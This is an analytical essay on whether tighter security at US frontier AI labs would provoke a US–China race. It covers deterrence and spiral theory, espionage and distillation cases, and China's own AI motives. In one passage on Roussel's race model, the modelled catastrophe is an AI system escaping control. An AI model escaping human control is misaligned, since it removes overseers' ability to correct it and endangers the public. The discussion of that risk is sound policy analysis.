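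AI progress is also hard to measure. Satellites could photograph Soviet missile silos, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) observes that AI "escapes easy counting" and that tests of its abilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments may therefore disagree about who is ahead. Sarah Kreps, applying Jervis's reasoning in her essay for the RAND collection, adds that the important advances are in datasets, private code and computing clusters that outsiders can't inspect. Companies also make many of the decisions on their own timetables, so a commercial step could set off an escalation that no government intended.

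Kreps concludes that the long, murky approach to AGI is more dangerous than its arrival. She prefers fast, moderately open development, with published test results and some indication of how much computing power each developer uses. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues nearly the opposite in the collection, that speed is dangerous because it leads companies to cut corners. Kreps's proposal is still useful for thinking about hardening because it does not require anyone to publish weights or methods. A lab could guard both closely and let outsiders follow roughly how capable its models were, so better security would not have to leave a rival uncertain about its capabilities.

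A state that expects to lose ground may want to attack preventively while it still can, and it could do so without open war. Mueller lists cyberattacks, sabotage, assassinations and missile strikes as possible means, and data centers, chip factories, power supplies and researchers as possible targets. He also notes that Beijing may prefer to let American companies make the expensive discoveries, collect the results through espionage, and count on putting them to better use. Hardening the labs would interfere with that plan. China has little reason to attack while it expects to keep up by spying, but if spying stops working, whatever it tries next could be more dangerous.

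Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might fail to stop the program, and the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons. It is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. They think an attack would be most likely if one country's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. They also think a race would increase the danger of any crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

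In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) examined three scenarios and judged the probability of war to be low in absolute terms. They also found that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The attacker would then be the leader, trying to stop others from catching up, which is the reverse of the usual worry. If Chinese planners reason the same way, they might worry more about what Washington might do to keep a well-guarded lead than about what the security concealed.

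### *The Manhattan Trap*

Some Americans have argued for a crash program to reach advanced AI before China does. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress recommended one modeled on the Manhattan Project. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept for the sake of argument what such proposals assume, which is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that anyone who believes this should be afraid to race.

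If an American superintelligence would put China at the mercy of the United States, Chinese leaders would have good reason to stop the project before it was finished, even at some risk of war. They might launch a limited attack on data centers or chip plants, betting that Washington would not retaliate with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about such a race in which the sides that were behind regularly turned to military conflict.

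If secrets leak, rivals can keep pace and the lead is illusory. Better security can prevent leaks, but it then gives rivals reason to fear the outcome, and they may intervene. Strict isolation and surveillance could also drive away talented researchers, and gathering the work in a few secure places would make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

Katzke and Futerman consider three conditions under which a country could race without a serious risk of war, and reject all of them:

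- Its rivals might not have grasped what superintelligence would mean. But then they would not be racing, and the country would have no reason to race either.
- It might hide how far it had got. But a project of this size needs so much electricity, equipment and staff that rivals would probably notice.
- Its rivals might expect to win. But this requires a race so close that nobody can spare time for safety.

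The espionage dilemma is a little too simple, because some leaks help a rival more than others. A spy might learn what a model can do without obtaining it, or steal weights that are already out of date. A rival that gets only this much is behind but still competing, and may be neither an equal nor desperate.

In the chain, China panics because it can't see into the labs, whereas *The Manhattan Trap* argues that China would act because it could see that it was about to lose. Greater openness would reduce the panic but could give China more reason to act in the second case, unless it also showed that nobody was seeking decisive superiority.

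Katzke and Futerman think a race is avoidable. They describe the choice as a trust dilemma, also called a Stag Hunt. In their illustration, a state scores 10 if both sides hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race, and 0 if it alone holds back. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice whenever the probability that the rival holds back is above one ninth, so even a very suspicious government should cooperate.

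The result depends heavily on the score of 0 for holding back alone, which seems mild for a country that would be at its rival's mercy. If that score is −50, restraint is better only when *p* is above about 86 percent. Katzke and Futerman could answer that racing deserves a much lower score too, since they think it risks war, loss of control over the technology and the end of democracy at home. Either way, hardening can lower *p*, because a government that knows less about its rival's labs has less reason to believe the rival is holding back. Katzke and Futerman think the government could still check, because a superintelligence project would need enormous data centers that are easy to observe.

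### Whether China is already racing

Hardening labs could provoke China into a race only if China is not already racing. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that, judging by its public statements and actions, China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They warn that it may feel compelled to if the idea of an AI race takes hold. They see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also doubt that the United States has raced consistently, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions.

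The sources they cite on China's conduct date from April 2026 or earlier, before the American directives of June. These sources are evidence that China was not visibly racing before Washington took its main steps to guard the labs, but they can't show how China has reacted since.

Rendall and colleagues rely partly on Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who has studied where the race narrative comes from. His chapter *The Most Dangerous Fiction* concludes that the story of a Chinese drive for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The article in Transformer, an online publication about AI policy, is by one of his co-authors and sets out much of their joint evidence. It reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed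 billions in government money to keep up. One official later decided that this was a sales pitch. Anthropic has since invoked the race to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, and Nvidia has invoked it to argue for looser ones.

The article also compares the story with what Beijing has published. The government's AI+ Initiative, a plan for spreading AI through the economy, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The latest five-year plan mentions general AI only as something China will explore ways to develop. The state has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a serious national project would need.

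This is good evidence that many Americans have described China's plans with more confidence than the record supports. It is weaker evidence about the plans themselves, because a secret program would not appear in a public document, and a claim can be true even if the people making it benefit from it. Some Chinese companies do have such ambitions. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap toward superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment.

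Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that officials and companies in both the United States and China use the idea of an AI race to resist regulation. This is compatible with Ó hÉigeartaigh's claim, which concerns a race to superintelligence rather than AI competition in general. If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, the misperception that could start the spiral is on the American side.

### Whether hardening alone would start the chain

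Most of these authors write about racing. Katzke and Futerman oppose a state-led sprint to superintelligence and say explicitly that a country can pursue a general technological lead without one. Rendall and colleagues object to the rush toward AGI and the rhetoric that goes with it. Neither work argues that a company threatens anyone by encrypting its weights or vetting its staff.

Mueller's essay deals with protection more directly and mostly supports hardening. He thinks most measures that protect AI facilities add little power to attack, and that spare capacity for recovering from an attack poses little or no threat to other countries. But he also thinks a country can't make itself as safe as possible and still reassure its rivals by remaining vulnerable. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend a more resilient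 AI industry as part of a strategy that they expressly do not offer as a way to win the race.

Security measures at a lab can't be used to attack anyone, but they can protect its lead. They stop a rival from catching up by theft or interfering with a project that frightens it. How much this matters depends on what the rival thinks the lab is for. If it thinks the lab makes commercial products, it has lost a business advantage, but if it thinks the lab is working toward military dominance, it has lost a means of stopping it.

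Confident predictions about the effects of firewalls and background checks are hard to justify, because even a far more drastic step has uncertain effects. *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, an essay from the research institute Forethought, considers what would happen if the United States merged its AGI efforts into one. The merger would probably make model weights harder for China to steal, but China might respond by trying harder to steal them or by blockading Taiwan to slow the project. The essay does not conclude whether a merger would increase or reduce racing.

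Secrecy might even calm a race. Roussel and colleagues describe an earlier model in which developers who know too much about each other's progress spend less on safety. In their own model, two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The pressure to race is strongest when the two are nearly level. Theft narrows the gap, so better security could make it easier for the leader to slow down, although in the model the laggard may also keep racing while the leader pauses. The catastrophe in these models is an AI system that escapes control. The models do not cover the fear of a rival's motives that drives a spiral.

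Hardening labs therefore looks unlikely to set off the chain by itself, but it is more provocative as part of a bid for supremacy. The June 2026 memorandum combined the two, and a Chinese official has little reason to read its paragraph on lab security separately from its stated aim.

### The objection that rivals already assume the worst

If Beijing is alarmed by American ambition, tighter security at the labs may not alarm it further. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and its 2025 AI Action Plan opened by describing a race for global dominance. Chinese leaders who already expect the worst can hardly become more suspicious because a lab screens its engineers. Mueller argues more generally that foreign audiences can almost always find words or actions that fit their existing suspicions, and that restraint may not change their minds much.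 If so, leaving the labs poorly guarded would win no goodwill and might allow the models to be stolen.

The strongest reply is that a government can expect the worst of a rival's intentions without believing that the rival will succeed. According to IAPS, doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence appears to be more common among influential people in China than in the United States. These doubters may think that Washington is seeking dominance with the wrong technology. If American intelligence agencies began to guard the labs like weapons plants, they might decide that Washington knew something they did not. Hardening would then raise their estimate of the danger, even though their opinion of American motives stayed the same.

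Chinese opinion is also divided, so American actions could still weaken support for AI safety there. During the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of the American plan had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. This fits Glaser's point about hard-liners. But it is a single remark, which Transformer reports through an American who was there, and it concerned a declaration about dominance, not the protection of labs.

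The reply is also a problem for the spiral argument. If China was not racing by the spring of 2026, then more than three years of chip controls and open talk of dominance had not pushed it into a race, and guards and firewalls are milder provocations. China may be closer to racing than it looks, but none of these sources shows how much more provocation it would take.

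## The view that weak lab security invites theft

Advocates of tighter security think the main danger is leaving the labs poorly protected. If a rival can copy an American model, it has less reason to pay for its own research, and the United States has less reason to be careful with a lead it could lose overnight.

### The case for locking down the labs

The best-known early statement of this view is "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's book-length essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the leading labs "treat security as an afterthought" and predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months.

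Aschenbrenner thought algorithmic secrets needed protection before model weights did. Stealing GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, would have done China little good because much better models were coming, but the labs were already developing the methods behind those later models. He estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result about threefold each year, which compounds to tenfold in two years and a hundredfold in four. A thief who took the methods could therefore gain as much as from a computing cluster ten or more times larger. By comparison, he guessed that American export controls had tripled the cost of computing for Chinese labs.

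He thought that some improvements would be cheap. Quantitative trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation, and labs could copy their practices. Stopping a determined state would take much more, including data centers cut off from the internet, security clearances, constant monitoring of staff and regular test attacks by the NSA. He did not believe companies could manage this without the government. A lab that accepts a 10 percent slowdown for security also falls behind its competitors, even if the country would be better off if every lab did the same.

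Later proposals mostly try to get around that problem. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, an article for the national security publication War on the Rocks, Arnold (2025) proposed rules in three tiers. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to publish safety evaluations, while the state enforced secrecy for weights and new methods. For the most dangerous models, the government would audit data centers, vet staff for security clearances, and classify both the models and the methods for building them as state secrets. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, took this position despite having written extensively about the harms of excessive government secrecy. He thought a full Manhattan Project might be unnecessary.

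Other proposals would give AI companies government help in exchange for stronger security. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, proposed giving AI companies privileged access to the electricity grid only if they took verifiable measures against foreign theft. IFP (2025), a Washington think tank, suggested using the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry, to speed up data centers while requiring stronger security. Khawam and Schnabel (2026), in *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, instead favor screening staff according to risk so that labs can keep recruiting the best researchers from abroad.

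In *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, published at the end of November, Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026) call on the White House, rather than Congress, to act. They argue that the security of frontier labs is a national security responsibility and that Washington should stop treating it as a private business decision. This goes further than the June memorandum, in which Trump offered partnerships only to willing companies.

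### Denial, punishment and the thief's sum

A government can deter theft by making it likely to fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial, or by imposing consequences on the thief afterwards, which they call deterrence by punishment. Denial includes encryption, isolation and staff vetting, while punishment includes prosecution, sanctions, retaliation and hack-back, in which the victim breaks into the attacker's computers.

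In the simplest account, a thief acts when

*p* × *V* > *C*

where *p* is the chance of success, *V* is the value of the prize to the thief, and *C* is the cost of the attempt, including any punishment the thief expects. The numbers below are invented, with values and costs in millions of dollars.

| Situation | *p* | *V* | *C* | *p* × *V* | Does the thief act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly guarded lab | 30% | 2,000 | 50 | 600 | Yes |
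| The lab isolates its weights and limits outgoing data | 5% | 2,000 | 50 | 100 | Yes |
| It also vets and monitors staff, so recruiting an insider costs more | 5% | 2,000 | 150 | 100 | No |
| The same defenses guard a much more capable model | 5% | 10,000 | 150 | 500 | Yes |

Hardening a lab mainly makes theft less likely to succeed and more expensive to attempt. It can also make stolen weights less valuable, for example if the lab ties them to particular chips so that a copy will not run elsewhere. Chip controls lower that value too, because a thief needs computing power to run a stolen model. The House Select Committee on China, in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026), cites an official American estimate that Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. It also cites reports that more than 400,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips could reach leading Chinese companies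 under new American licensing rules. Those sales would make stolen weights more useful.

As the last row shows, defenses that protect one model may be too weak for the next. Aschenbrenner took some comfort in thinking that American security "only" has to stay ahead of the effort China puts into espionage, and he doubted that Chinese leaders yet understood what AGI would mean. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution specialist on China, told the House committee in April that AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers. If that is right, frontier models are worth less to Beijing than many Americans suppose, and moderate defenses may be enough for now, unless conspicuous security convinces Beijing that the models are worth more.

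If a lab is weakly guarded, punishment alone must be severe to deter theft. Suppose the United States identifies and punishes one attempt in five. In the first row, the thief expects a net gain of $550 million, so the penalty would have to exceed $2.75 billion to deter the attempt. Once the lab has cut the chance of success to 5 percent, the expected gain falls to $50 million and any penalty above $250 million is enough. Better security could therefore allow the United States to deter theft with a smaller, more plausible threat.

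*The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 Council on Foreign Relations report by Ferren, Segal and Doshi, concludes that American efforts to deter Chinese cyberattacks have not changed China's behavior. American offensive operations have disrupted individual campaigns but done little to reduce China's capacity for more. The report is mainly about power grids, water systems and similar networks, where China may want access for use in wartime, so it does not directly measure deterrence of theft from AI labs. Its recommendations include harsher penalties and better defenses, which the analysts expect to make the United States "a far costlier target" but not an impenetrable one.

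The calculation also leaves out repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 5 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 40 percent. Each new attempt may also take less effort than the last, because the thief has already studied the network or recruited someone inside. A lab therefore needs to detect and respond to failed attempts as well as keep intruders out.

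### The evidence of theft

The strongest evidence is a criminal case in which a jury convicted a former Google software engineer in January 2026 on 14 counts of economic espionage and trade secret theft. According to the House Select Committee on China, this was the first American conviction for economic espionage involving AI. The engineer had taken more than 1,000 files about Google's AI supercomputers while secretly serving as chief technology officer of a startup in China.

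The charge requires that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents, but not that a government ordered it. The files described computing infrastructure, not model weights. The case also shows that punishment can be slow, since the thefts took place in 2022 and 2023.

The committee makes a much broader claim, that China's AI companies would not be competitive without Western chips and equipment and the abilities they have stolen from American models. It says openly that it uses "steal" in a broad sense, covering some conduct that is plainly unlawful and some that existing law may not reach. Much of the report deals with chips that Chinese companies buy, rent or smuggle. Its evidence about the models themselves is mostly about distillation, or training on another model's answers. Three American companies made accusations:

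- OpenAI reported in February 2026 that most of the hostile distillation on its platform appeared to come from China, and occasionally from Russia. It said DeepSeek had used third-party routers to hide where its requests came from.
- Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of nearly 700 per account.
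- Google reported a sharp rise in such attacks, not all of them from China. One campaign used more than 100,000 prompts to extract its Gemini model's reasoning abilities.

These figures are often repeated, but they come from the same few sources. Toner (2026), in testimony for the Senate Judiciary Committee, cites the same three companies' documents. So does the America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, which adds a similar complaint from Elon Musk's xAI. The companies hold the account records, so outsiders can't easily check the totals, and all of them would benefit from restrictions on Chinese competitors. Still, several rivals have described much the same conduct, and the committee found a large open market in disguised access. One Chinese wholesaler it identified handled more than $1 million of model use a day.

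Much of that traffic may have nothing to do with distillation. The committee also found vendors on the shopping site Taobao selling access to ordinary consumers, who presumably just want a model that is not available in China. The committee does not establish that Beijing directs the campaigns, either. It points out that the resellers' traffic runs over the networks of China Telecom and China Unicom, which must cooperate with the state, but much ordinary Chinese internet traffic does too.

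People also disagree about whether distillation is theft at all. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao (2026), writing from Tsinghua University in Beijing, describes it as a common technique with an ambiguous legal status that American companies have used on one another. That is a fair point about the technique, but it is a weak defense of using thousands of false accounts. In an April memo reported by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that foreign products made by distillation might appear comparable "on select benchmarks" at a fraction of the cost. He also warned that the copiers could strip out a model's safeguards.

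The usual security hardening would do little against distillation. A lab could keep its weights on an isolated network, reach the top of RAND's security scale, and still sell its model's outputs to distillers whose accounts look legitimate. The remedies are identity checks, detection of unusual usage and, for the most capable models, fewer customers.

Chinese labs can also gain from American work without deceiving anyone. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, reports that American firms build training data and sell it to Chinese labs. Guarding the labs can't prevent these sales because they are legal, but Dagher argues that Washington could stop them under existing law.

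The 24 months in Aschenbrenner's prediction have now passed. He expected American labs to be years ahead if they could keep their secrets, but Ferren and colleagues put the lead at only months. A large leak could explain the smaller lead, but so could good research in China, which the House committee says has some of the world's best AI engineers. None of these cases shows a Chinese lab obtaining a major training breakthrough through espionage, although a successful theft might never be discovered.

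### How exposed the labs are

In October 2026 the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of planting a listening device. Officials said the aim was to capture sensitive conversations about the company's technology, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The criminal complaint, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026), alleges that the engineer wrapped a recorder in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television in an executive conference room. OpenAI staff found it about two days later, and the following week found a similar device in a bag the engineer had left unattended.

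CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* (2026) reports that the accused engineer is a Saudi national, so the case is not evidence about China. The engineer is presumed innocent. If the allegation is true, an employee with no authority to enter the executives' meeting room got in and left a recorder there. OpenAI's security staff found the device quickly, which suggests they were alert. Secret recording suits the theft of algorithmic secrets, because people discuss them aloud, and no cap on outgoing data would stop it.

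Outsiders have also broken in through the companies' computers. In *The frontier labs are about to hand superintelligence to China*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, Harjas (2026) writes that cybersecurity startups have broken into frontier labs within hours. One of them, Hacktron, took control of two OpenAI employee accounts in July. According to the Tom's Hardware article that Harjas cites, Hacktron also reached OpenAI's internal codebase and proposed a harmless change to prove it had access.

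A state would have far more people and time than a startup, so Chinese intelligence could presumably get at least as far. But the OpenAI break-in does not show that an attacker could have reached the weights, which a lab may guard much more closely than its code. A spy could still learn a good deal about training methods from internal code, and an employee's account could help them decide whom to approach.

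The more alarming claims rest on thinner evidence. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote that Chinese agents were probably downloading all American AI research every night, but called this his own assumption. If China had all that research, its labs would probably be level with the American ones by now, unless a shortage of chips was holding them back. Arnold relies on an April 2025 report by Gladstone AI, a company with close ties to the federal government. The report described attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyze a data center, and a way to reconstruct a small model's architecture from the power consumption of the machine running it. Both findings concern what an attacker could do, not thefts that have happened.

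Former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July that American intelligence agencies should devote more resources to protecting AI companies from foreign spies (Defense One, 2026). The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* identifies the models that labs keep for internal use as the most serious exposure. The public has no access to these models, so a rival can't distill them through a customer account and has more reason to steal them.

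### A lead that can be stolen

The second argument for hardening concerns safety. A developer that is comfortably ahead can stop to test a model, study its failures and fix them. If a rival can steal the model, the developer can no longer count on having that time.

Suppose an American lab is 12 months ahead of a rival and wants to pause for six months to do safety work. If its secrets are secure, it will still be six months ahead when it resumes. But if the rival steals the model at the start of the pause and needs one month to get it running, the rival will be five months ahead by then. A lab that sees this risk may decide not to pause.

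Aschenbrenner's worst case is the theft of a model that can do AI research by itself. The thief could use copies of it to build better models quickly, even if its own researchers had been far behind. Both countries would then be racing toward superintelligence, and each would be afraid to take precautions that the other might skip. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, but a lead of one or two months would leave none. North Korea or a terrorist group might also obtain the model through theft.

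The fear of theft may be enough to cause the race. A lab can't prove that its weights haven't been stolen, because a theft may go unnoticed. If American leaders come to share Andreessen's assumption, they will act as though the US has already lost its lead.

It is less certain that labs would use a secure lead for safety work. American labs compete with one another as well as with China, and a company two months ahead of its nearest American competitor can delay only two months before losing that lead, even if the Chinese labs are a year behind. Aschenbrenner himself says this competition makes companies unwilling to accept a small slowdown for security, and a longer delay for safety would set them back further. Better security can preserve the lead over China, but it would probably take an agreement among the labs or pressure from the government to make them use it for safety.

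Harjas starts from the same danger but concludes that it makes no sense for the United States to let its labs push the frontier until they are secure against states. Aschenbrenner wanted a crash security program while development continued. He recognized that if security came too late, the country would have to choose between handing superintelligence to China and waiting at the risk of losing its lead. Harjas's position follows more directly from the argument, because each advance makes the labs' work more valuable while it is still easy to steal. It is also harder to carry out, since a pause by American labs would not stop work in China.

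### Opportunity and resolve

This view resembles Jervis's deterrence model. In both, weakness encourages an ambitious rival, and it is easier to be firm early than late. But the deterrence model is about resolve. Hitler made larger demands because he had concluded from earlier concessions that Britain and France would not fight. Weak lab security gives a spy an opportunity to steal, which the spy can take even while believing that the Americans are as resolute as ever.

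Resolve matters more for punishment. If the United States repeatedly catches thieves and does little, a rival may reasonably conclude that theft is safe. The House committee makes this argument when it says the growing number of cases shows that "deterrence is failing". The growth might also reflect more investigations, so the number of cases alone doesn't prove the committee's claim.

A poorly secured lab would tempt a state that seeks only security as well as an expansionist one. A government that fears permanent inferiority may regard stealing a model as an easy way to stay safe, and certainly a less dangerous one than attacking a data center. In the thief's calculation, *V* can stand for conquest, profit or relief from fear. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told the House committee that China has grand ambitions but that its weaknesses in capital, talent and semiconductors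 push it toward illegitimate means. The same weaknesses would also push a country motivated only by fear toward such means.

Evidence of Chinese theft therefore does little to show that China is expansionist. The United States also spies on foreign AI, which Trump made an intelligence priority in June, and few Americans would take that as proof that their country plans conquest. To show that the deterrence model applies, its supporters would need evidence of what China intends to do with the technology.

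This favors policies that deny thieves access over policies that punish them afterward. Security measures work whether the thief is driven by greed or fear, and the defender doesn't have to know the motive or who broke in. Sanctions and retaliation require identifying the culprit, and they may confirm the fears of a state that stole to protect itself. Prosecuting individual thieves carries less of this risk and still discourages attempts.

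This view also suggests protecting algorithmic secrets and unreleased models first, because a thief could use them to build the next generation of models and could not get them through a customer account. Security requirements should apply to all frontier labs at once, so that no company falls behind by complying. Since a frightened rival that can no longer steal may turn to sabotage, the labs would also need backups and spare capacity to recover from an attack.

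## The view that China's AI ambition has its own causes

The arguments about provocation and theft both assume that the security of American labs changes what China does. A third view is that it changes very little, because China has its own reasons to pursue advanced AI. If so, China is already trying hard, mainly for reasons other than fear of the United States, so hardening the labs would add little to its effort and restraint would do little to reduce it.

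### The 2017 plan and its successors

The best evidence for this view is the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released in July 2017. The plan, in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), sets out three steps.

| Year | Goal | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Keep pace with the most advanced countries | 150 billion yuan | 1 trillion yuan |
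| 2025 | Lead the world in some technologies | 400 billion yuan | 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Become the world's "primary AI innovation center" | 1 trillion yuan | 10 trillion yuan |

*A vision for AI development* (2026), in the state magazine Beijing Review, valued China's core AI industry at more than 1 trillion yuan in 2025, which was the target for 2030. Officials have some freedom in deciding what counts as AI, so this official figure is better evidence of their commitment than of technical progress.

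The industry ministry followed in December 2017 with an action plan for 2018 to 2020, which contained some measurable targets, according to DigiChina's *Translation*. AI was still one priority among many in the 2021 five-year plan. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counted six mentions of AI in that plan and 52 in the one China adopted in March 2026.

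### Six motives

Growth and productivity feature heavily in both the 2017 plan and the latest five-year plan. In 2017 the State Council hoped AI would invigorate an economy undergoing difficult reforms. The latest plan, as translated in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, describes weak demand, pressure on jobs and incomes, and an aging population. Part of the planners' response is the "AI+" initiative, which extends to factories, farms, clinics and schools. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* concludes that Beijing is prioritizing this kind of broad use instead of focusing exclusively on the frontier. China's aging population would give it reason to want robots and medical software even if American labs such as OpenAI did not screen their engineers.

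Technological self-reliance is also an old aim. In 2017, five years before Washington restricted chip sales, the State Council complained that China lacked high-end chips, core algorithms and important software. But American pressure has clearly strengthened this aim. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society observes in the DigiChina forum that the 2021 plan treated chips as part of ordinary industrial upgrading, while the new plan puts much more weight on breaking bottlenecks and controlling critical technologies. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China adds that the state can do little more to speed up chip engineering. It is therefore trying to waste less of the computing power it has, by pooling data centers in a national network and moving organizations onto large cloud services.

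China's desire for prestige is older than either plan. *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) traces the country's approach to AI to a long habit of treating science as a means of development and state-building. One example it gives is a 1980s Beijing subway mural that celebrates paper, printing, the compass and gunpowder. In August 2026, *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, presented the Kimi K3 model as a member of the "China team". At that summer's World AI Conference, Xi Jinping hailed a new international AI organization headquartered in Shanghai as a milestone, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Prestige still depends partly on rivals, since a country can lead only by getting ahead of others, so an American breakthrough might make Beijing try harder even if it frightened no one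 there.

Military modernization is the motive hardest to separate from American behavior. In the 2026 plan, officials promise to speed up the development of "unmanned, intelligent combat forces and counter-capabilities". The defense publisher Janes calls this a transition to "intelligentised" warfare. Armies plan against other armies, so some of this effort is probably a reaction to the United States. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) notes that some analysts date the AI competition to around 2014, when the Pentagon adopted its Third Offset strategy to widen its technological lead over China and Russia. But that strategy concerned American military power, not the security of American AI labs.

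Chinese leaders also want AI for domestic control. The State Council wrote in 2017 that AI could detect "group cognition and psychological changes" in time for officials to act, and called its role in maintaining social stability irreplaceable. The 2026 plan lists public security management and cyberspace governance among AI's uses. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that officials want AI used throughout the economy in ways they can monitor and steer. The same motive can hold AI back, because a party that values control so highly has reason to be wary of a system that might escape it. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column in Singapore's Straits Times, argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use the technology to tear society apart.

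Competition among companies and local governments keeps China's AI effort going with little direction from the central government. According to Schaefer, local officials raced to build data centers to meet their targets, often without checking whether there was enough electricity or demand. Bloomberg Intelligence counted nearly 1,000 large language models in China, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026).

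Charles Sun of Yale explains in the DigiChina forum how the state uses this rivalry for its own goals. The finance ministry has proposed that officials treat domestic products as 20 percent cheaper when they compare bids. Subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centers that install Chinese AI chips. The developer Zhipu adapted its models to Chinese chips before the five-year plan was final, because public contracts increasingly depended on it. The private rush into AI dates back to at least 2017, when DigiChina's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* described a surge of investment and showmanship among companies as the State Council announced its goals.

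### What the timing shows

China's AI ambition can't have started as a response to American chip controls, tighter security at American labs or Trump's directives, because it predates all three. The 2017 plan came five years before the controls of October 2022 and almost eight years before Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their security in 2025. Even the latest five-year plan came three months before the directives of June 2026.

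Critics can reply that Americans prompted the 2017 plan in other ways. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. The Obama White House then published reports on the future of AI and on a federal research strategy. In May 2017, two months before the State Council released its plan, AlphaGo beat the leading Chinese player, Ke Jie. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked Americans in 1957.

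The State Council's explanation gives this reply some support. The council wrote that the major developed countries were treating AI as a national strategy and issuing plans for it, and that China had to seize the initiative. That description fits the White House reports, although the council names neither the United States nor AlphaGo in its account of the strategic situation.

But Chinese officials had already issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016, months before the White House reports. The plan, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) as *"Internet+" Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*, was meant to carry out a 2015 State Council directive on bringing the internet into other industries. That directive came before AlphaGo's victory over Lee. The American developments probably made AI more urgent and prominent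 in Beijing, but officials were already interested in developing it.

These events can also motivate a government without threatening it. A government that sees a foreign program win at Go may want its own, just as a company copies a competitor's successful product. Weaker security at American labs would not remove that desire.

Timing is much less useful for explaining why the effort grew. Washington imposed the chip controls on October 7, 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT less than eight weeks later, on November 30. Kot notes that some observers trace the Chinese companies' scramble for frontier models to ChatGPT. The jump from six mentions of AI to 52 could therefore reflect alarm about the controls, excitement about the technology, or both.

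### A floor under the effort

China's AI effort can come both from its own ambition and from its reaction to the United States. In Richardson's equations, grievance sets a minimum for a state's effort, and reaction to a rival can raise the effort above it. To use invented numbers, suppose that American pressure on China totals 10 units, one of them from lab security, and that restraint equals 1. China's effort then settles at its grievance plus 10 times its strength of reaction.

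| | Strength of reaction | Grievance | Effort now | Effort without lab security | Effort without any American pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly independent | 0.2 | 8 | 10 | 9.8 | 8 |
| Mostly reactive | 0.8 | 2 | 10 | 9.2 | 2 |

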